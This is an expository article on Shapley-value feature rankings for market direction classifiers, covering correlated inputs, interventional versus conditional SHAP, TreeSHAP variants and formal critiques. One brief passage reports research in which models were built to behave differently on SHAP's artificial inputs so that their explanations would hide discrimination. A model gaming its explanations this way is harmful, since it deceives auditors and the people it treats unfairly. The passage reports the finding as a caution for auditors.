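# Shapley feature importance in short-horizon market direction classifiers: when the ranking misstates what the model uses

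## Market direction classifiers and Shapley values

A market direction classifier is a statistical model that outputs the probability that a price will be higher at the end of a short, fixed horizon, from a tenth of a second to a few days. People who build or supervise such models usually want to know which of the inputs, or features, matter most. They often rank the features by Shapley values, which divide credit using a rule from game theory and are usually computed with a software library called SHAP. Direction classifiers are an awkward case for this method because nearly all their features come from the same price series. The features therefore overlap, and it is not obvious how to divide credit among inputs that carry much the same information.

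### Labels and inputs

Write the price at time $t$ as $P_t$ and the horizon as $h$. The classifier learns from past cases that carry the label

$$y_t = 1 \ \text{ if } P_{t+h} > P_t, \qquad y_t = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

*Technical Analysis Meets Machine Learning* (2025) uses the simplest direction label for bitcoin, with 1 for a positive return and 0 for a negative one. *A Frequency-Controlled Comparison of Tick- and Minute-Based Information Bars for Cryptocurrency Markets* (2026) sets the horizon at three calendar days. In *Exploring Microstructural Dynamics in Cryptocurrency Limit Order Books*, Wang (2025) used horizons of 100 milliseconds to one second and also tried a third label, "flat", for moves smaller than a threshold. The choice of threshold matters because if it is so wide that 95% of cases count as flat, a model that always predicts "flat" is 95% accurate.

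Other studies predict the return, whose sign gives the direction. Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk (2026), in *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure*, forecast the returns of five cryptocurrencies over the next three seconds. Their model is strictly a regression rather than a classifier, but it uses the same inputs and explanation method as the classifiers.

Feature lists vary little from study to study. *Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning* (2026) lists the standard features for predicting next-day direction as moving averages, lagged returns (the returns of the last few days), the relative strength index (RSI) and moving average convergence/divergence (MACD). RSI compares recent gains with recent losses. It equals $100\,G/(G+L)$, where $G$ is the average daily gain over the last 14 days and $L$ is the average daily loss, so a value near 100 means that the price has risen with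 almost no declines. MACD is a fast moving average of the price minus a slow one, conventionally over 12 and 26 days. Most lists add volatility, usually the standard deviation of returns over a recent window.

At horizons of seconds the main inputs come from the order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell at each price. Order-book imbalance compares the quantity on offer from buyers, $Q^b$, with the quantity from sellers, $Q^a$, at the best available prices:

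$$I = \frac{Q^b - Q^a}{Q^b + Q^a}.$$

Queue imbalance runs from −1 (only sellers) to +1 (only buyers). *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book* (2015) studies how well it alone predicts the direction of the next move in the mid price, the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask.

### Why the inputs correlate by construction

Take daily log returns $r_t$, which add up over time, and suppose that they are independent with the same variance $\sigma^2$. The $k$-day return ending today, $R_k$, is the sum of the last $k$ of them. The $m$-day return ending today, with $m$ larger than $k$, contains those same $k$ terms plus $m-k$ older ones. The older terms are independent of $R_k$, so the covariance of the two returns is just the variance of the shared part, $k\sigma^2$. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

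$$\operatorname{corr}(R_k, R_m) = \frac{k\sigma^2}{\sqrt{k\sigma^2}\,\sqrt{m\sigma^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{k}{m}}.$$

So 5-day and 10-day returns correlate at 0.71, and 10-day and 12-day returns at 0.91. *Custom v. Standardized Risk Models* (2014) covers the case $k=1$, which compares the latest daily return with the longer return that contains it. For a five-day return, the formula gives a correlation of 0.45. These correlations don't depend on how markets behave and would also appear in a series of coin flips.

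Price levels are far worse, because a log price is, up to a constant, the return since the series began. Today's level and yesterday's are therefore returns over overlapping windows of $t$ and $t-1$ days. After 250 days, the same formula gives a correlation of $\sqrt{249/250}$, or 0.998. Moving averages of the price have the same problem.

Real feature tables contain many such overlaps. *A Hybrid LSTM-XGBoost Framework for Multi-Horizon Stock Return Prediction* (2026) has fourteen indicators, including simple moving averages over 5, 10, 15 and 30 days and rates of change over 10 and 21 days. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.69 between the two rates of change. The indicators also include the MACD line, its nine-day average (the "signal line") and the MACD histogram, which is the MACD line minus the signal line, so any two of the three determine the third exactly. The 28 features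 in *A Frequency-Controlled Comparison* include volatility over 5, 10 and 20 bars (a bar is one row of aggregated trading), and RSI appears on both of the lists that make up the set. If squared returns were independent, the 10-bar and 20-bar variances would have a correlation of roughly 0.71 by the argument above. The true figure is probably higher because calm and turbulent spells tend to last.

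Order-book features behave the same way. Wang computes the imbalance from the best price level and again from the sum of the best five levels, so the second measure includes the quantities used in the first. Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk deliberately excluded deep order-book levels and redundant aggregates but still found groups of correlated features, with similar patterns across all five coins.

Highly correlated features are not necessarily redundant. Today's opening price and yesterday's close have a correlation of almost 1, but the small gap between them is the overnight move, and a model needs both prices to calculate it.

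### The usual model and the usual test

Gradient boosting is the standard model for tables of this kind. A decision tree sends each case through a series of yes/no splits ("is the 5-day return above 1%?") and ends in a number. Gradient boosting trains many shallow trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. In a classifier, the total $F$ is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $p = 1/(1+e^{-F})$ converts it into a probability. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the three well-known implementations.

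Boosted trees' lead over other models is a little less secure than it was. *V4FinBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting bankruptcies, describes them as consistently among the strongest performers on financial tables. But *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared them with neural networks and pretrained "foundation" models on 3,030 datasets from many fields and found that no family dominated. On order-book data, Wang found no significant differences among six models ranging from logistic regression to deep networks. With unfiltered data and a half-second horizon, all six scored between 0.41 and 0.45 on the three-way task, where guessing among equally common classes would give about a third. Wang's data come from a single trading day, so they are weak evidence about markets in general, but near-ties like these matter for what follows.

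Tests of a market direction classifier have to keep the data in time order. If an analyst shuffles the days and holds out a random fifth of them, the model trains on days that come after the ones it is tested on. Walk-forward testing avoids this. In *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction*, Chen (2026) applied it to the last 800 trading days of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies, predicting each day with a model trained on all data up to the day before. Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk used a rolling window of fixed length and left a gap between training and test periods, so that slow-moving features could not carry information across the boundary. Walk-forward testing produces a series of models, about 800 in Chen's procedure, so a single importance chart has to describe one of them or some average.

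The accuracies are usually modest. In Chen's test, XGBoost got the direction right on 58.45% of days, with a 95% interval from 54.94% to 62.08%. LightGBM reached 52.82%, hardly better than the 52.57% from predicting a rise every day. Logistic regression reached 71.09%, which would be very high for a pure forecast of a stock index. This task is not quite a pure forecast, because the label compares today's close with yesterday's and the model already has today's opening price, which includes the overnight part of the move. *XGBoost Forecasting of NEPSE Index Log Returns with Walk Forward Validation* (2026) reports 65.15% for the main stock index of Nepal, a much less liquid market.

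When most of the outcome is noise, even the best possible model reduces error only slightly, so models that capture the weak signal with quite different features perform almost equally well. Semenova and colleagues (2023) add in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noise leads analysts to choose simpler classes of model, in which a larger share of the models performs nearly as well as the best one. The set of these near-best models is called the Rashomon set.

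### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley published the value in 1953 as an answer to a question about cooperation: if a group earns something together, how much should each member get? Let $N$ be a set of $n$ players, and let $v(S)$ be what a subset $S$ of them would earn without the others. Player $i$'s marginal contribution to $S$ is $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, and the Shapley value is a weighted average of these contributions:

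$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

If the players enter a room one by one in random order, the weight is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ are inside when $i$ arrives. So $\phi_i$ is what $i$ adds on arrival, averaged over all orders.

This is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires that the values add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. Symmetry requires that two players receive the same value if they add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them. Under the null player axiom, a player who never adds anything receives zero. Additivity requires that when two games with the same players are added together, each player's value is the sum of their values in the separate games. Sobolev's encyclopedia entry *Shapley value* gives Shapley's own list, which had only three axioms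 because one combined efficiency and the null player axiom. Later writers mostly use four. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms determine the value of a given game even if they are applied only to that game, its subgames, and their sums and differences, which is reassuring when studying one particular model.

To explain a prediction, one treats the features as players and the model's output as the earnings. Here is a case small enough to do by hand. A classifier outputs 0.50 on average and 0.60 today, and it has two features, the 5-day return and the 20-day volatility. With only today's return known, its expected output is 0.56; with only today's volatility known, 0.52. There are two orders. If the return comes first, it adds 0.06 and volatility then adds 0.04. If volatility comes first, it adds 0.02 and the return then adds 0.08. The averages are

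$$\phi_{\text{return}} = \tfrac12(0.06+0.08) = 0.07, \qquad \phi_{\text{volatility}} = \tfrac12(0.04+0.02) = 0.03,$$

and together they account for the 0.10 by which today's output exceeds the average.

Evaluating the model with "only today's return known", as in the example, requires a decision about volatility, because a trained model needs a value for every feature. The interventional Shapley value fills in missing features with values drawn independently of the features that are present, while the conditional Shapley value uses values that are plausible given those features. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that machine learning models are not coalitional games by default. The axioms guarantee a unique answer only after someone has turned the model into a game, and the choice of game makes a large difference when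 features are correlated.

### From Shapley regression to TreeSHAP

Statisticians used Shapley's formula on correlated predictors well before SHAP existed. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes an earlier method, Shapley regression values, for linear models whose inputs are strongly correlated. The analyst trains a separate model on every subset of the features and compares their predictions, so there is no need to substitute values for missing features. With the 28 features of *A Frequency-Controlled Comparison*, this would require training $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, models. Later methods kept one trained model and simulated the absence of a feature by averaging over values from the training data. This made the calculation practical, but these methods estimate what the existing model outputs when a feature's value is hidden, rather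 than what a model trained without that feature would output.

Lundberg and Lee unified several feature attribution methods in a framework they called SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. They showed that only one way of splitting a prediction into a sum of feature effects has three properties: the effects add up to the prediction (local accuracy), a missing feature gets no credit (missingness), and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination (consistency). They defined the values with conditional expectations, but because those are hard to estimate, they suggested treating features as independent in practice. Under this assumption, a linear model with weights $w_i$ has $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, the weight times the difference between today's value and its average.

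*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which calculates exact Shapley values for boosted trees. It follows all subsets of features down each tree at once, so the running time no longer grows exponentially with the number of features. A model with 1,000 trees of depth ten and 100 features took 0.08 seconds to explain. TreeSHAP can handle each tree separately because Shapley values are additive, meaning that the values for a sum of trees are the sums of the values for each tree.

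The same paper gives the best argument for preferring SHAP to the older importance scores in tree libraries. Suppose a model predicts disease risk for four patients, one with each combination of fever and cough. Its output is 90 for the patient with both symptoms, 10 for the patient with cough alone and 0 for the other two. Cough has the larger effect, and the Shapley values for the patient with both symptoms are 35 for cough and 30 for fever. "Gain", the older score, adds up how much each feature's splits reduce the error. If the tree splits on cough first, that split reduces the summed squared error by 2,500, and the later split on fever reduces it by 3,200, so gain ranks fever higher. A feature can lose credit under gain just because the tree splits on it earlier. Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures the rise in error, does not have this fault.

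### From single predictions to a ranking

Shapley values explain one prediction at a time. Arsenault, Wang and Patenaude (2024), in *A Survey of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Financial Time Series Forecasting*, suggest that this is what a portfolio manager wants when deciding whether to trust today's signal, whereas a developer who is choosing inputs wants a summary over the whole dataset. The usual summary is global importance, the mean absolute Shapley value over $T$ predictions:

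$$\text{importance}_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |\phi_i(x_t)|.$$

If the 5-day return has a Shapley value of +0.07 on one day and −0.05 on the next, its global importance over the two days is 0.06, the mean of the absolute values. Using absolute values keeps upward and downward pushes from canceling.

The formula for global importance does not include the outcome $y_t$, so it measures how far a feature moves the model's output, whether or not that brings the output closer to what the market did. Permutation importance and a variant of SHAP that explains the model's loss instead of its prediction both use the outcome, but the SHAP rankings in market studies are seldom based on either.

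A feature's Shapley value also depends on whether the model's output is expressed as a probability or as log-odds. According to its documentation, the SHAP library uses log-odds by default for XGBoost and LightGBM classifiers. Raising the probability from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95, half the distance, adds 0.75. This is often harmless for a direction classifier because most of its outputs lie near 0.5, where each percentage point adds about 0.04. It matters more for an overfitted model with extreme probabilities. It also matters when comparing models, because the library explains scikit-learn's random forest classifiers in probabilities.

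In Chen's benchmark, the explained quantity is even further from direction. The XGBoost model forecasts the closing price, which is then compared with yesterday's close to get the direction. The SHAP values therefore explain the level of the forecast price. They rank today's open and the most recent prices highest, which Chen reasonably calls simple and plausible. But a feature could dominate the price level and have little effect on whether the forecast is just above or just below yesterday's close.

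### Three meanings of "the model uses this feature"

*Tabular Deep Learning for Algorithmic Trading* (2026) reports that its XGBoost model "relies predominantly on technical and market-based features", based on a chart of mean SHAP values. For buy signals, technical features account for 50.87% of the total and fundamental features, such as company accounts, for 43.73%. In a logistic regression for the same signals, the fundamental share is 14.44%. Both figures may well describe their models correctly, but they cannot both be the share that fundamentals have in moving the market. The word "relies" leaves unclear whether the chart supports a claim about the model or about the market.

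An input to a market direction classifier can be important in at least three senses. First, the fitted model may depend on it, so that changing the input while holding the others fixed changes the output. A trading desk needs to know this if a data feed might go wrong. Second, accuracy may suffer when the model is trained without the input. This matters to a firm deciding whether to keep paying for order-book data. Third, the input may carry information about where the price will go, regardless of what any particular model does with it.

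A Shapley ranking can correctly describe which features a model uses but misstate which ones it needs or which ones carry information about the market. Suppose a feature table contains the 10-day and 12-day returns, which correlate at 0.91, and the trees happen to split only on the 10-day return. Changing the 12-day return has no effect on the output, so an interventional ranking correctly puts the 10-day return near the top and the 12-day return at zero. If we remove the 10-day return and retrain, the new trees can split on the 12-day return instead, and accuracy will probably fall only slightly, even though the removed feature ranked near the top. The zero is also wrong as a measure of the 12-day return's relevance to the market, since the two returns carry nearly the same information.

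Conditional Shapley values would give the 12-day return some credit. Chen and colleagues point out that they spread credit among correlated features even when the model does not directly use all of them. The resulting ranking better reflects which features carry information about the market but is a less accurate account of which ones the trees use. Overfitting can also make a feature's influence on the model differ from its predictive value. A boosted model that has fitted noise will change its output with a feature that has no bearing on the next price. That feature can rank high, which is accurate enough as a description of the model, even though the model would predict better without it.

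## Theory for one fixed model: how correlated inputs share credit

A fixed model can have two different Shapley rankings on the same data, depending on how the calculation fills in missing features. Interventional and conditional values are equal when the features are independent, but they can rank different features first when the features come from overlapping windows of one price series. A linear model with two features is enough to show how.

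### Closed forms for two features

Suppose a model's output, such as the log-odds from a logistic regression, is $f = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are Gaussian features with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation $r$. The expected output is 0 when neither feature is known and $f$ when both are. The interventional and conditional calculations differ only in the expected output they use when only one feature is known.

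The interventional calculation draws the missing $x_2$ without regard to $x_1$. Such draws average 0, so the expected output with only $x_1$ known is $b_1x_1$. Adding $x_1$ after $x_2$ also changes the output by $b_1x_1$. The order therefore makes no difference, and

$$\phi_1 = b_1x_1, \qquad \phi_2 = b_2x_2.$$

The correlation has dropped out entirely. In the conditional calculation, knowing $x_1$ makes $r x_1$ the best guess for $x_2$, so the expected output with only $x_1$ known is $(b_1 + r b_2)x_1$. By the same argument, it is $(b_2 + r b_1)x_2$ with only $x_2$ known. If $x_1$ comes first, it adds $(b_1 + r b_2)x_1$. If it comes second, it adds what is left, $f - (b_2 + r b_1)x_2 = b_1(x_1 - r x_2)$. The average of the two is

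$$\phi_1 = b_1x_1 + \tfrac{r}{2}(b_2x_1 - b_1x_2), \qquad \phi_2 = b_2x_2 + \tfrac{r}{2}(b_1x_2 - b_2x_1).$$

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the same formulas. The terms with $r$ move credit from one feature to the other without changing the total, $f$. Global importance is easy to compute here because the mean absolute value of a zero-mean Gaussian variable is about 0.80 times its standard deviation.

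### Credit for a feature the model never reads

If the model uses only the 5-day return $x_1$, then $b_1 = 1$ and $b_2 = 0$. Let $x_2$ be the 10-day return, with $r = 0.71$. The conditional Shapley values are $x_1 - 0.355x_2$ for the 5-day return and $0.355x_2$ for the 10-day return, which gives global importances of about 0.63 and 0.28. The unused 10-day return therefore gets nearly half as much credit as the 5-day return. The interventional importances are 0.80 and 0.

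The conditional importance of a feature the model does not use grows with its correlation to a feature the model does use. For a model that uses the 10-day return but not the 12-day return, with $r = 0.91$ between them, the conditional importances are 0.49 for the 10-day return and 0.36 for the 12-day return. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the limiting case, in which two binary features always take the same value and the model uses only one. Conditional values then split the credit evenly between them.

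The same thing happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten features, but conditional values also gave credit to the other seven. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model of five-year mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using a survey of 25,535 people. The model did not use body mass index (BMI), but when they included it among the features to explain, it received conditional credit and the other features received less.

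This credit reflects a real relationship in the data, since knowing the 10-day return alone helps predict the model's output. That may be useful to an analyst checking whether the model indirectly trades on 10-day momentum. But if the data feed for the 10-day return fails, the output won't change, so a desk that used the conditional ranking to choose which feeds to monitor would be watching the wrong one.

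### Large credits that cancel

Now let $x_1$ be today's opening price and $x_2$ yesterday's close, both standardized, with a correlation of 0.999. Let $x_3$ be an independent feature, such as order-book imbalance, and let the model be

$$f = 10(x_1 - x_2) + x_3.$$

The model uses only the gap between the two prices, which is the overnight move. The gap has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2(1-0.999)}$, or about 0.045, so the two prices together move the output by 0.36 on average, compared with 0.80 for the imbalance.

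The interventional values are $10x_1$, $-10x_2$ and $x_3$, with global importances of about 8, 8 and 0.8. Each price gets ten times the importance of the imbalance, although the two prices together have less than half its effect. When both prices are two standard deviations above their means, one is credited with about +20 and the other with about −20. These credits nearly cancel in the prediction, but not in global importance, which averages their absolute values. The conditional importances are about 0.18 for each price and 0.80 for the imbalance, so the imbalance ranks first.

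So for a reader who wants to know what drives the output from day to day, conditional values mislead in the first example and interventional values mislead in the second. The interventional values still correctly show how the output responds to an error in one input. If a bad tick shifts the opening price by one standard deviation and leaves the close unchanged, the output moves by 10, and the conditional ranking does not show this. Adding the two signed credits before taking the absolute value gives 0.36 for the pair under either method. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) proposes reporting dependent features as groups in this way.

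### Queries outside the data

The large interventional credits in the second example come from evaluating the model on days that could not happen. When the calculation pairs today's open with a close from a randomly chosen day, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 1.41 instead of 0.045. The typical overnight move in these inputs is about 32 times as large as in the market.

Some queries are impossible by definition. For example, drawing the MACD histogram independently of the two lines that define it breaks an identity that every real row satisfies. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a feature that is the product of two others, and Rozenfeld gives the example of a person under 16 who holds a driver's license.

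A linear model extends the same straight line into the empty region, but trees behave more arbitrarily there. A decision tree divides the whole input space into boxes and gives each box an output, even if most of the box contains no training cases. For a query with an open of 120 and a previous close of 80, a tree that splits only on the open returns what it learned from days when the index was near 120, while one that splits only on the previous close returns what it learned near 80. These trees can make nearly the same predictions on real days, when the two prices are almost equal. Training doesn't favor either answer for the impossible query, because it measures error only on days that occurred. Interventional values average over many such answers, so they partly reflect the arbitrary outputs trees give where there is no data.

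This also makes deception possible. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on a protected feature for realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP's sampling method generates. As a result, the explanations made the models look fair.

Rozenfeld regards this as a practical problem caused by sparse data and poor extrapolation, and thinks better modeling can partly fix it. That seems right for moderately correlated returns, but it is less reassuring for price levels, where almost every query is far from the data.

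### What TreeSHAP computes

The SHAP library offers two versions of TreeSHAP, and *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) explains how the setting `feature_perturbation` selects between them. The value `"interventional"`, which the paper gives as the default at the time, produces interventional values by drawing the missing features from a background dataset. If an analyst passes in only the model, without a background dataset, the library uses `"tree_path_dependent"` instead.

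When a tree splits on a known feature, path-dependent TreeSHAP follows the branch that the case would take. When the feature is missing, it follows both branches and uses counts stored in the tree to weight each by the share of training cases that went that way. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe the result as a biased estimate of conditional values. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) traces the error to an implicit assumption that the features a tree splits on are independent of the remaining ones.

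To see the problem in a small example, suppose a tree uses only the signs of the 5-day and 10-day returns. The returns are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.71, so their signs match on 75% of days. The tree outputs 0.54 if both returns are up, 0.46 if both are down, 0.44 if only the 5-day return is up and 0.56 if only the 10-day return is up. Its average output is 0.50, and we want to explain its output on a day when both returns are up.

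The tree can split on either feature first and end in the same four leaves. If it splits on the 5-day return first and only that return is known, the calculation follows the "up" branch, where 75% of the cases also have a positive 10-day return. The expected output is $0.75\times0.54 + 0.25\times0.44 = 0.515$, which is the correct conditional expectation. If only the 10-day return is known, the calculation weights the two branches of the first split equally and gets 0.55, which is the interventional expectation. If the tree splits on the 10-day return first, the calculation gives the conditional expectation when only the 10-day return is known and the interventional expectation when only the 5-day return is known.

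| Method | 5-day return, percentage points | 10-day return, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | −1.00 | +5.00 |
| Conditional | +0.50 | +3.50 |
| Path-dependent, 5-day split first | +0.25 | +3.75 |
| Path-dependent, 10-day split first | −0.75 | +4.75 |

The two trees make identical predictions for every input, yet the 5-day return raises the output in one explanation and lowers it in the other. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) proves the general point with a similar pair of trees whose path-dependent values also have opposite signs. Interventional values don't have this problem because they depend only on the model's outputs, not on how its splits are arranged.

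Path-dependent values also differ from conditional ones for features that the trees never split on. As Kumar and colleagues point out, the trees contain no information about such a feature, so its path-dependent value is zero. If a market study reports "TreeSHAP values" without naming the setting, readers can't tell which of these quantities it ranked.

### The dispute over which version is right

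Janzing and colleagues argue that Lundberg and Lee's shortcut of treating features as independent already gave the right quantity. They distinguish a property of the world from the number that someone feeds into a program. The 5-day and 10-day returns move together in the market because they share five days of trading, but an analyst can change one number in the program and leave the other alone. The inputs cause the output in this limited sense, and interventional values measure that effect. A large advantage of this argument is that it doesn't depend on the causal relationships in the market, which are unknown.

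Sundararajan and Najmi criticize conditional values for violating the axiom that a feature gets zero if changing it never changes the model's output. The usual answer, from Chen, Covert and colleagues, is that Shapley's axioms apply to the game and not to the model. When the game uses conditional expectations, the 10-day return contributes to it even though the model never reads that feature. This answer is correct, but it doesn't settle which game to use.

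Their other, practical objection is that conditional values require the average output over cases that match today's on the known features, and continuous data may contain no such cases. If each of today's feature values is unique in the dataset, the only match is today itself. The first feature in the order then gets credit for the whole prediction, and averaging over all orders gives every feature the same credit. This would happen with returns recorded to several decimals. Analysts can average over near matches or fit a model of how the features relate, but each choice changes the credit assigned, and real data has no true values to check it against.

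Aas and colleagues defend conditional values because real features are seldom independent, so a method that assumes independence can give very wrong explanations. They estimated the missing values in several ways, including a Gaussian model, which uses the correlations between all the features, and an empirical method that gives more weight to past cases similar to the current one. They compared these methods with Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP, which samples missing features independently of the known ones. With three Gaussian features and a linear model, all of the new methods were more accurate than Kernel SHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

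That result depends on how Aas and colleagues measured accuracy, which was by error relative to exact conditional values. Janzing and colleagues also compared the two approaches, on linear models, and found interventional values more accurate. But they measured accuracy against each coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is the interventional value. Each experiment therefore shows how well a method estimates the quantity the researchers had chosen as the reference.

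Chen, Janizek and colleagues instead choose the type of Shapley value according to its purpose. In their first test, a logistic regression predicted which borrowers would default on a loan. They replaced each applicant's features with average values, starting with the highest-ranked feature, and recorded how fast the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is almost guaranteed for a linear model, because the interventional value is exactly how far the output moves when one feature is set to its mean.

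Their second test is more informative because the correct answer comes from outside the model. They used real gene activity measurements from leukemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They trained a lasso regression, which tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values. The interventional ranking did about as well once they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight across correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

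By this reasoning, a desk that worries about faulty feeds should use interventional values, and a researcher looking for market signals has some reason to prefer conditional ones. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) disputes the same paper's further claim that being true to the model is best for most applications, arguing that interventional values remove a model from the setting in which people use it. A direction classifier runs only on inputs that markets produce, so its behavior on other inputs matters mainly when something breaks.

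Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22, because interventional values require querying the model on impossible inputs, while conditional values depend on which features the analyst decides to list. The two-feature example from the previous section illustrates the second problem. Volatility added 0.02 when it came first and 0.04 after the return, so its credit was 0.03, against 0.07 for the return. If two vendors supplied the return, it would be listed twice, and the second copy would add nothing once the first was known. Volatility would come first in one third of the orders and follow at least one copy of the return in the other two thirds, so its credit would be $\tfrac13(0.02) + \tfrac23(0.04) = 0.033$. Each copy of the return would also get 0.033. All three features would therefore tie, even though the return originally had more than twice the credit of volatility and the model's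 predictions would be unchanged.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise that weights the model's output at each artificial input by that input's probability, so impossible days have little effect. The credits then add up to a difference in probability-weighted outputs, which is harder to interpret than a difference in predictions. The method also still requires estimating the probabilities.

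Researchers have not settled on one approach. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional values as the standard, while *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) presents the two as alternatives, one true to the model and the other true to the data.

### Causal variants

Other proposals use knowledge of what causes what. Frye and colleagues' asymmetric Shapley values count only the feature orders in which causes come before their effects, instead of counting all orders equally. Heskes and colleagues' causal Shapley values use a causal graph to work out how setting one feature would change the others.

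For the model that reads only the 5-day return, the split of credit depends on the assumed order. If the 5-day return always comes first, it receives all the credit, and its global importance is 0.80 while that of the 10-day return is 0. If the 10-day return always comes first, it receives $0.71x_2$ and the 5-day return receives the remainder, $x_1 - 0.71x_2$, so each has a global importance of about 0.56.

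Rozenfeld argues from this that conditional values treat correlation as causation and are therefore unsound. With two features, they are exactly the average of the values from two causal accounts, one in which $x_1$ drives $x_2$ and one in which $x_2$ drives $x_1$. The algebra is right, but the conclusion holds only if one reads the credits as causal effects. One can also read them as the information each feature carries about the output, since correlated features carry information about each other.

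Neither causal account is true for overlapping returns, because the 10-day and 5-day returns are both sums of the same daily returns and neither causes the other. Chen, Covert and colleagues object to causal methods in general because the graph is unknown in most applications. Here we know how the features are calculated, but we have no reason to put one window before the other. A causal order makes more sense for features with separate origins, such as an interest-rate announcement and the trading that follows it.

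### Formal criticisms

Kwon and Zou (2022) argue that conditional Shapley values often rank features incorrectly. Shapley's formula gives equal weight to what a feature contributes at each position in which it can be added, from first to last, although contributions at some positions may be more informative than at others. Their method, WeightedSHAP, learns the weights from data instead.

In Kwon and Zou's test for two features, the more influential feature is the one that, known alone, brings the expected output closer to the actual output. For $f = 1.5x_1 + x_2$ with Gaussian inputs, a calculation shows that conditional Shapley values pick the wrong feature in about 2.5% of cases when the correlation is 0.2 and about 9% when it is 0.6. This agrees with Kwon and Zou's finding that the region of inputs where the features are misordered grows with correlation.

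The misordered cases, however, arise when two features that usually agree point in opposite directions. With a correlation of 0.6, take $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -2$, so that the output is −0.5. The expected output is 2.1 given only $x_1$ and −3.8 given only $x_2$. The first guess is closer, so $x_1$ should rank first, but the Shapley values are 2.7 for $x_1$ and −3.2 for $x_2$, which rank $x_2$ first by magnitude. A guess of 0, made without knowing either feature, would have been closer than both. The same is true in every misordered case of this model at either correlation, so it isn't obvious that the closer of the two guesses identifies the more influential feature.

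Kwon and Zou also tested gradient boosting models on real datasets, where WeightedSHAP's top features recovered the models' predictions faster than Shapley's. WeightedSHAP has a built-in advantage on this test because it chooses its weights to minimize the same recovery error, and ordinary Shapley weights are among its options. The better evidence is that its top features also predicted the real outcomes more accurately, though the weights were not chosen for that purpose. Kwon and Zou acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of a good attribution.

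Huang and Marques-Silva make a more sweeping objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction, whatever values the other features take. They show that an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero Shapley value and a relevant one can have a value of zero, even for the same prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in boolean functions of any number of variables.

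The milder form of the problem can occur with only two features. Suppose a model outputs 1 for a rise if the 5-day return or the order-book imbalance is positive, and 0 otherwise. Each is positive half the time, independently of the other. On a day with a positive return and a negative imbalance, the return alone guarantees a forecast of a rise, so the imbalance is irrelevant. The imbalance still has a Shapley value of −0.125, compared with +0.375 for the return.

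That negative credit reflects a shift in expectation, which is what Shapley values measure, so it isn't an error in the ordinary sense. With nothing known, the chance of a "rise" output is 75%, and a negative imbalance alone lowers it to 50%. Huang and Marques-Silva instead ask what guarantees the result. Their definition suits a rule-based system that has to justify a decision, but it fits a market classifier less well because a guarantee must hold for every combination of the remaining inputs, including those that never occur. They show that a high Shapley value doesn't establish that a prediction depended on a feature in their sense, even when features are independent. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the question of which kinds of functions are affected to later research.

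In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) study methods that, like SHAP, assign credits that add up to the prediction and treat sums of models additively. They prove that, for sufficiently flexible classes of models, such methods can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. Kumar and colleagues give an example with one input, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. At $x = 1$ the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the Shapley value is +2. The function peaks at $x = 1$, so any change in $x$ lowers the output, but a user might conclude from the positive Shapley value that a higher $x$ would raise it.

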